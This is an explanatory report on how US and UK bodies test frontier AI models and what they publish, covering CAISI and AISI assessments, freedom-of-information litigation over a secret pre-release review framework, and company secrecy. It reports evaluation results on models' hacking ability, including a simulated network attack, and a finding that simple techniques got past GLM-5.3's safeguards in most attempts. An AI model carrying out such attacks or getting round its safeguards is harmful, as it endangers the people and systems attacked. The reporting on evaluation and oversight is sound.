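The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives its newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the center's reports use the name CAISI.

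CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The two older agreements have since changed to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that, under the agreements, developers may supply a version with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then measure what a model can do, even if the public version would refuse.

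Within a week of announcing the May agreements, the Commerce Department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link to them led first to an error message and later to CAISI's site.

### The June halt and what came after

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. The instruction reportedly came as concern grew that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and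 working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

Some accounts of the halt exaggerate how much the public lost. NIST lists only a handful of public CAISI reports on particular models. The table shows five from before the halt and three from after it. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports more than 40 published evaluations, which may instead be roughly the number of tests CAISI had carried out.

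| Date | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the UK) | Anthropic | United States |
| December 2024 | o1 (with the UK) | OpenAI | United States |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek | China |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
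| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Moonshot AI | China |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), so the halt was either short or never covered Chinese models. The table also suggests that public reports on American models had stopped before the June instruction. CAISI had apparently published none since December 2024, before Trump took office.

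One innocent explanation for this pattern is that the Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without Z.ai's cooperation or having to protect Z.ai's secrets. CAISI needs the developer's help to test an unreleased American model, and a report could expose a weakness before the company has fixed it.

But CAISI also has to promote American interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include assessing foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. These tasks give it more reason to publicise the flaws of Chinese models than those of American ones.

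### What a CAISI report contains

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a government can publish about a model with dangerous abilities. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each one into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

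The public therefore learns something about American models, as points of comparison. CAISI ran these tests with the American companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, so the scores measure the models' ability rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. To measure that, CAISI ran separate tests with the safeguards on, in which GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

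CAISI withheld the biological questions and its set of 30 malicious hacking requests, though it described the kinds of activity the requests covered and explained how it scored the answers. The report shows that CAISI can publish useful results without revealing test material, which weakens the argument that the risk of misuse justifies withholding all reports. An attacker could still use a single score to choose a model, but the developers of GLM-5.2 had already advertised its coding ability.

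Readers can also compare published government results with a company's claims. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so a sceptical reader might discount its findings. CAISI had published its own assessment of the model's hacking ability twelve days earlier.

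Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the National Security Agency but argued that public findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

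Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was concerned about what the resumed reports left out. Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The administration's 2025 AI plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results where appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report fits his complaint, since it has no section on censorship, though it covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards. Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the halt and explain why CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days in the job.

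CAISI has kept publishing its methods. In November 2026 it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", how much a model helps someone do more than they could without it, and invited comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test it built with CAISI from 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale announced results for about 30 models, the best of which answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, but did not release the test data.

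### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models with their developers' cooperation and decides case by case what to publish. In February 2024, it promised to release selected results but leave out commercial secrets and information that was sensitive or related to national security. It also said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests. These exceptions are broad, and readers usually cannot tell which one explains a missing result or whether a test took place at all.

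The institute sometimes publishes results without naming the models. In May 2024 it released findings on five publicly available models, identified only by colour. Readers could learn what such models can do in general, but not how a particular company's claims compared with the government's results. The institute named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it published its joint tests with the Americans later that year.

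Like CAISI, AISI is now most open about models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. They released the Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Defenders could therefore read about the model's hacking ability before attackers could run their own copies.

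The most informative test in the Kimi K3 assessment was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

The testers said these results might overstate the danger because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems if someone gave it access to the network and told it to. They were less certain of their estimate of its overall hacking ability than of those for other models because it came from a single test.

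The two governments gave much less detail about the American models. In the written results, they averaged the strongest models' results together. They also wrote that four publicly released models with private weights had completed the simulated attack, but did not name them in the text. Readers who want to know how one of those models performed must rely mainly on its system card.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts CAISI, which the White House has been able to sideline, with AISI, the British government's main office for AI testing. The two do differ in that the White House can interrupt CAISI's publishing. But AISI's openness also depends on government policy and on companies' willingness to cooperate, because British law does not require it to publish its test results.

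### American rules for the government's own AI

Governments are more open about the rules for AI that their own agencies use. In the United States, the main rules are in memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued in April 2025. The memo deals with uses such as sorting benefit claims or analysing medical scans, and it requires agencies to publish three kinds of document:

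- an AI strategy, from the larger agencies
- a plan for complying with the memo, updated every two years
- a list of the agency's AI uses, updated at least once a year

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and maintain suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to have a human review it and to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to existing systems. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

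OMB's combined list for 2024, which agencies compiled under an earlier memo, had more than 1,700 AI uses from 37 agencies when it came out that December, up from about 700 the year before. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, because OMB had given agencies more detailed instructions. Agencies classed 227 of the uses as affecting rights or safety, the category that "high-impact" has since replaced.

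An entry in the list shows that a system exists and what it is for, which is often enough for a journalist or a patient to start asking questions. It usually doesn't include the full risk assessment. Agencies also decide which uses are high-impact, so an agency that wants to avoid the extra work has a reason to describe a system as only advising its staff.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish lists of their individual uses of AI, and M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems. The public lists therefore omit some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI, such as choosing military targets.

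### Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The British government publishes fewer entries, with more detail in each. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. Each record begins with a short description for general readers, followed by a longer part on who is responsible for the tool, what data it uses, how staff use its output and what risks the organisation has identified.

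In February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to use the standard. By January 2025 only 33 records were public, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which considered this too few. Departments can withhold all or part of a record, for instance to protect national security, but secrecy is unlikely to explain such a small number. The long template takes work to complete, and departments face no penalty for being late.

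The American list is therefore better for finding out which systems exist, and a British record is better for understanding one of them.

### A policy with a public text and a secret annex

On 24 October 2024, Biden published most of National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but kept part of it classified. The public text mentions a classified annex on sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

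The public text described which agencies would test AI models for which risks. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of companies' models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would carry out classified tests in their own fields. A public companion document limited how agencies could use AI for national security. For example, it prohibited them from using AI to remove human control over critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

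The Biden memorandum disclosed how the work was divided but not the tests themselves, which is close to what critics want for the Trump administration's review framework. But the memorandum did not have to specify for developers exactly when the government would want to review a model.

It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. It carried out part of Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. That did not cancel the memorandum, but the same day Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. Presidents do not have to publish such memoranda or announce their withdrawal. In practice, some of the division of work survives. CAISI's mission still includes leading unclassified tests for the same three dangers, although Executive Order 14409 assigns the classified tests of hacking ability to other agencies.

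### The lawsuit over military leaders' use of AI

The Defense Department is exempt from the public lists, so The War Horse, a nonprofit news outlet that covers the military, has sued to learn how the department's leaders use AI. It requested the records on 31 July 2026 and filed suit on 15 September, as its lawyers announced in Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

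The request covers records that the defence secretary, the deputy secretary, other senior officials and key advisers created when using generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text or images). The lawyers want to know whether officials have entered classified or other sensitive information into commercial products, whose owners might keep it. The lawyers report that the department missed the legal deadline for producing the records, though they call this a refusal in their announcement.

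The announcement describes possible risks and does not cite a case in which a senior official exposed secrets this way. The department has agreements to run models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks. Staff could lawfully enter some secret material there, but entering the same material into a public chatbot could be a serious breach.

The department would have good reason to withhold many of the prompts, since they could contain operational plans. A log showing which tools each official used, and on which network, would be much less sensitive. The War Horse could also use it to answer part of its question, because a leader who used AI only on approved classified systems would pose a different risk from one who used a public chatbot for official work.

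## Freedom of information requests and the exemptions that block them

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the US review framework, relies on the Freedom of Information Act, as The War Horse does. It requested the framework a week after officials finished it. On 30 October 2026 the government replied that it would withhold every page. Some of the government's reasons look weak, but no ruling on them appears to have become public by early December.

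### How a US request works

Anyone can make a request, including a foreign citizen or a company's competitor, and the requester doesn't have to give a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release the records, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. If it agrees, it must hand them over promptly, which a federal appeals court has interpreted as typically within days or a few weeks of the decision, according to FOIA Wiki's *Releasing Records*.

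Agencies often miss these deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that both the number of requests, 1.7 million, and the backlog reached record highs in the 2025 fiscal year. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. Many reporters now use the law only for long projects such as books.

A requester can ask the agency to process their request ahead of others. They usually have to show that their main activity is informing the public and that the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. The agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to prioritize the request.

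If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must remove that part and release whatever it can reasonably separate from it. For example, an agency can't withhold an entire ten-page report just because two paragraphs are exempt.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court. The requester has to argue about records they haven't seen, so judges normally make the agency produce a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The index describes each withheld record and states which exemption the agency is claiming and why.

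Under the U.S. Code's *§ 552. Public information; agency rules, opinions, orders, records, and proceedings*, a judge decides afresh whether the agency can withhold the records. The judge can read them in private and must rule for the requester unless the agency justifies withholding them. In practice, judges give a lot of weight to officials' sworn statements about national security.

Since 2016, for most exemptions, an agency has also had to show that it can foresee harm from disclosure, unless another law prohibits the disclosure.

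### Protect Democracy's requests and lawsuit

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's science and technology office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asks for the full text of the framework and for records identifying the companies involved and the framework's legal authority.

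It made three matching requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House announced on 14 July. Companies and agencies use it to coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities, including those that AI models find.

ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. The *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June, although only 13 new requests arrived in those three months. The science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way. The other two agencies did not acknowledge theirs within ten days.

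Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for three of the agencies. It could sue that early because the law lets a requester separately challenge an agency's refusal or failure to expedite a request. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records, with a Vaughn index, by 30 September.

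Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) conceded that such early orders are uncommon, but cited cases in which judges granted them because the records would otherwise have come too late. In 2006, a judge ordered faster processing of a request for White House visitor records before the midterm elections. Protect Democracy argued that the framework would go out of date just as quickly, since developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release could go through the secret review. It also pointed to people who had to make decisions without seeing the rules, including investors and California legislators working on AI standards.

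On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to models
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

It had therefore stopped asking for a full list of the companies that had joined or been invited. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September. Such agreements usually set a date for an answer and still let the agency claim exemptions.

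### The reply of 30 October

The government answered for all four agencies in one letter with a Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy posted online. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. The breakdown below comes from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
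|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

In the index, the government explains that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. This suggests that AI companies propose their own customers and officials then clear them. The earliest message listed dates from the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to some organisations. The latest dates from mid-September, so officials were still clearing partners more than two weeks after the lawsuit began.

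The index has no entry for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The agencies may have found no such document, or the terms may be in records they didn't consider part of the request.

The government also wrote that it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe of the framework, because Executive Order 14409 already states publicly how long the government's access can last and what the framework should cover. Releasing passages that only repeat the order would reveal nothing new. The judge could read all seven pages in private in a few minutes and decide which passages, if any, need protection.

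### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers a record only if officials have properly classified it under an executive order. The main rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009. An official with the authority to classify must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of important systems. Officials may not classify something to hide a violation of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

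Protect Democracy argues that the framework is unclassified. Its *Complaint* (2026) cites the White House official's remark to Axios about not broadcasting everything that is unclassified, and notes that Executive Order 14409 does not classify the framework. Protect Democracy said it was not asking for the tests or for the threshold at which a model needs review.

The remark is of limited help to Protect Democracy because the official was anonymous and spoke of "things" in general, and a judge will rely mainly on sworn statements. Courts normally hold the government to an earlier disclosure only if it was official and revealed the same specific information.

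Officials can also classify a document after someone has requested it. Obama's order then requires them to consider each document individually, and the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official must personally take part or direct the work. This is meant to stop junior staff from classifying a file merely because a journalist has asked for it.

The date of classification therefore matters. If officials classified the framework on 31 July, they would have to explain how they could go over it with company staff four days later. If they classified it after 7 August, the government would have to show that a sufficiently senior official took part and explain how publication could still do damage when several companies already knew the contents. A plausible answer is that a few companies can keep the contents secret, while publication would let foreign intelligence services read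 them immediately.

The government's letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't match any of the three levels in Obama's order: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The wording may just be loose, but the government should have to specify the level in its sworn statement.

The 28 messages raise a similar problem, because officials sent them to AI companies and are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email. The government's best argument is probably that the messages are more sensitive together than separately. Obama's order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not. A complete list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool could help an attacker choose a target,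 even if one name would not.

Exemption 1 could therefore justify withholding some names and some passages on security. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework's ordinary procedures, such as how a developer applies for a review.

### Exemption 3: the 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 applies to records that another law requires the government to keep secret. The government cites as one such law the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to let companies warn one another and the government about attacks without fear of lawsuits or publicity.

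The law protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator describes an attack or a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or the internet address that malicious traffic comes from. A defensive measure, such as a filter that blocks that address, is used on a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. When companies give either to the federal government under the law, officials must withhold it from the public "without discretion". The law also exempts copies shared with state and local governments from those governments' disclosure laws.

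The framework doesn't seem to fit either description. Officials wrote it and presented it to companies, whereas the law protects information that companies share with the government. If the framework quoted a vulnerability that a company had reported, the government could remove that passage and release the rest.

The messages about trusted partners fit the exemption no better, since a customer's name does not describe an attack or a way to stop one. The government could argue that giving defenders early access to a model is a defensive measure, but a list of who gets the model does not describe the technique they use it for.

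The law would suit GOLD EAGLE much better, because companies use that clearinghouse to share information about vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy believes the clearinghouse depends on the law's protections. But none of the 30 withheld records appears to be a vulnerability report.

The 2015 law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Its expiry would not have helped Protect Democracy much, because the law would still protect information that companies had already shared, and the newest withheld message dates from 17 September. A stronger objection to the withholding is that the law never covered these records.

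### Exemption 4: confidential business information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential. The Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made the exemption easier to use.

The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received from customers using food stamps. Lower courts had long required evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

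An AI company can meet this test fairly easily for an unpublished risk assessment. For example, a developer might publish an edited risk report and give CAISI the full version. If the developer has shown the full version only to people who must keep it confidential, and CAISI has promised to keep it confidential too, the unpublished passages are probably exempt. The exemption doesn't cover the published passages, because the company no longer treats them as private.

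The company could normally object before an agency released its material, and it could sue to stop the release. This gives an agency that wants to avoid a dispute a reason to side with the company. Under the 2016 rule, the agency may still have to explain what harm it foresees from release, but judges disagree about how much this requirement adds to the Supreme Court's test.

The government's claim over the trusted partners is partly reasonable. Companies often keep customer lists private, and a competitor could use one to approach another developer's customers. If the AI companies gave ONCD their lists in confidence, the names on them could well be exempt.

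But the officials' decision to clear a customer did not come from the company. Exemption 4 covers the government's own writing only where releasing it would reveal what a company submitted. General conditions in the messages, such as rules on how partners must secure a model, would be the government's own work, and officials could release them with the names blacked out. A partner that has already announced its access also has less to protect.

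In the Argus Leader case, the Department of Agriculture had released the names and addresses of the shops in the programme and withheld only their sales figures. It considered participants' identities less sensitive than the details of their business. If the government argues that trusted partners differ from these shops because publicity might make them targets, it is making a security argument, which belongs under Exemption 1.

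### Exemption 5: drafts, advice and final policies

Exemption 5 covers internal government memos and letters that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government cites privileges under it for discussions before a decision, confidential legal advice and presidential communications.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of the first privilege in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The retailer Sears wanted memos in which the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to bring complaints over unfair labour practices. A memo against bringing a complaint ended the matter, so the Court treated it as a final decision that the agency had to release. A memo in favour only started a case, and the agency could withhold it as part of its lawyers' preparation.

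The Court reasoned that officials give franker advice before a decision if they know it will stay private. Publishing an explanation of a decision already made does much less to discourage frank advice. The public also has a stronger interest in the rules an agency adopted than in ideas it rejected, and without this limit, agencies could govern people by secret law.

The draft executive order is therefore a good candidate for Exemption 5. It dates from nine days before President Trump signed the final version. According to the index, it includes a discussion about legal authority between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Readers could compare the draft with the published order to see which ideas officials had dropped, which the privilege is meant to prevent.

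The government cited this draft as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the agencies have no later document on it, Protect Democracy could win access to the framework and still not learn what legal authority officials think they have.

The framework is harder to withhold under *Sears* because a White House official called it complete and officials presented it to the companies expected to follow it. The government may reply that the document is still evolving, a reason it has reportedly given for keeping it private. But in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the test is whether an agency treats a document as its final view, and warned that calling it a draft does not settle the question.

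Showing the framework to companies weakens the claim further. Exemption 5 covers communications within the government, and an agency generally loses the privilege that protects discussions before a decision if it voluntarily shares the document with outsiders. Protect Democracy would need to establish that the companies saw the same text rather than just hearing a summary.

The presidential communications privilege may be the government's strongest argument for withholding the framework, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. It protects communications with the president, and some with close White House advisers, about presidential decisions. In 2013, however, a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to release a directive on foreign aid that President Obama had signed and sent to agencies. The judge held in *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department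 of State* that the privilege did not cover a final, unclassified directive that had circulated widely in the government. That ruling does not bind other judges, but the framework also circulated outside the government, to private companies.

A separate part of the Freedom of Information Act also helps Protect Democracy. It requires agencies to publish the general policies they have adopted, or make them available online, even if nobody requests them. The exemptions still apply, so agencies can withhold properly classified passages, but the requirement weakens the argument that they can treat an adopted policy as private by default.

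### How British law compares

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also lets anyone, anywhere, request records, and public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer. Under most exemptions, officials can withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The four American exemptions at issue in Protect Democracy's case have no such test, so an important public debate does not by itself defeat a valid claim of confidentiality.

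| Reason for secrecy | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Exemption 1, if officials have properly classified the record | Section 24, if secrecy is needed to safeguard national security, with a public interest test; section 23 for material from or about bodies such as GCHQ, with no such test |
| Commercial interests | Exemption 4, if the information is a trade secret or confidential | Section 43, if it is a trade secret or disclosure would probably harm someone's commercial interests, with a public interest test |
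| Confidence | No separate exemption, though Exemption 4 covers much of the same material | Section 41, if the public body got the information from someone else and could be successfully sued for disclosing it |
| Policy-making | Exemption 5, mainly for drafts and advice | Sections 35 and 36, normally with a public interest test |

The UK's Freedom of Information Act would cover a request for the AI Security Institute's full report on an unreleased model, because the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Section 41 of the act could protect the documents that the developer supplied in confidence. This exemption has no separate public interest test, but a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether disclosure was a breach of confidence.

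Officials produced the institute's own conclusions, so the department would have to rely on another exemption, such as section 43, and show how disclosing the conclusions would be likely to harm the developer. Even then, serious evidence that a model was unsafe would count in favour of release. Any part that came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, would be exempt under section 23 regardless of the public interest.

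Section 35, which covers the making of government policy, has a similar practical effect to *Sears*. It can still apply after ministers announce a policy, but the case for secrecy usually weakens because officials no longer need to debate the policy in private. A British version of the completed review framework would therefore be harder to withhold than the advice that led to it, unless security required secrecy.

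If a public body in Britain refuses a request, the requester can ask it to reconsider, then complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal. Public bodies can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. For central government the limit is £600, or about 24 hours of staff time.

*Elsbury v Information Commissioner* reached the tribunal in 2025. Thomas Elsbury had asked the tax authority, HMRC, about its use of AI in checking companies' claims for research tax credits. HMRC first acknowledged that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any, arguing that an answer could help people cheat the tax system. The Information Commissioner accepted this argument, but the tribunal overruled the Commissioner and ordered HMRC to say whether it held the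 information.

The tribunal found that the public interest favoured an answer, because taxpayers needed to be able to trust how HMRC assessed their claims. HMRC's earlier admission had also made its later silence hard to defend. The tribunal did not decide whether HMRC had to release the contents, and its ruling does not bind other tribunals. The case also concerned an exemption for law enforcement and tax collection, so it gives little indication of how a British judge would treat an AI company's trade secrets.

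### Documents these laws cannot reach

Protect Democracy is asking for the government's rules. Even if the request fully succeeds, it would not give the public any AI company's internal risk assessment, because American and British law give requesters no right to a document that only the company holds.

The government's right to demand a document doesn't make that document subject to freedom of information requests. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that research data produced by a group of doctors with federal funding were not agency records, because the government had never obtained the data, even though it had the right to. By the same reasoning, the public can't use a request to get a risk report that CAISI could ask a developer for until CAISI has a copy.

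A developer could probably keep a sensitive report from becoming a government record by letting officials read it on the company's computers without giving them a copy. The officials' notes would be government records, although exemptions might cover them. British law also covers information that a company holds on a public body's behalf, such as files that a contractor stores for a ministry, but a developer's own risk report does not fall into this category merely because officials have read it.

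The US law also doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest staff in the White House Office. ONCD is a separate agency that accepts requests, but according to its *FOIA and Legal* page, it does not process them for the White House Office. If only the president's personal advisers had a copy of a document about the framework, Protect Democracy could not use the law to get it.

The confidential filings that companies make under the California, New York and Illinois AI laws are another gap, even though state agencies hold copies.

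## Why companies withhold parts of their risk policies

Freedom of information laws do not cover a risk policy that only the company holds, so how much the public sees depends largely on the company's reasons for secrecy. Companies say they withhold parts of their policies to protect trade secrets and prevent theft or misuse. Critics suspect that companies also want to avoid lawsuits, keep an advantage in talks with regulators and protect their reputations.

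### Trade secrets

A detailed policy can contain trade secrets, such as the design of a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a test that took months to build. It can also reveal what a company expects from its next model, which competitors could use to adjust their plans. Developers cite commercial sensitivity when they redact documents, and both SB 53 and the EU code accept this reason. Anthropic made a related argument in November 2026 when it redacted evidence about the speed of its research from a METR assessment, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

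A company's rule to delay a release if its safeguards are too weak has no value as a secret. If a competitor copied it, the company would lose nothing and the public would probably be safer.

No company appears to have argued in court that its whole risk policy is a trade secret. The closest case concerns training data.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013, a law due to take effect three days later. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected them.

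The law covers any system released since January 2022 and available to Californians, regardless of the developer's size. It has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

xAI claimed that California's training data law is unconstitutional because it takes the company's property without compensation, forces the company to speak and is too vague to follow. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

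The property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides, and the Court held that it could have a claim for data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Such a claim depends on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data.

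Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law applies to models released before California passed it, when developers had no warning that they would have to describe their data. That helps xAI's case, but xAI also has to show that a summary would reveal a secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries, and if the Attorney General accepts those, xAI would need to explain why its own would reveal more. xAI has also posted a summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties.

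CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from a group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. But a selection of material can be a trade secret even if each item in it belongs to someone else or is already public. xAI's better argument is that competitors could learn from its choices.

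On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general, according to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he complained of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

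The speech claim depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- The most lenient test lets a government require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the duty is not unjustified or too burdensome.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass.

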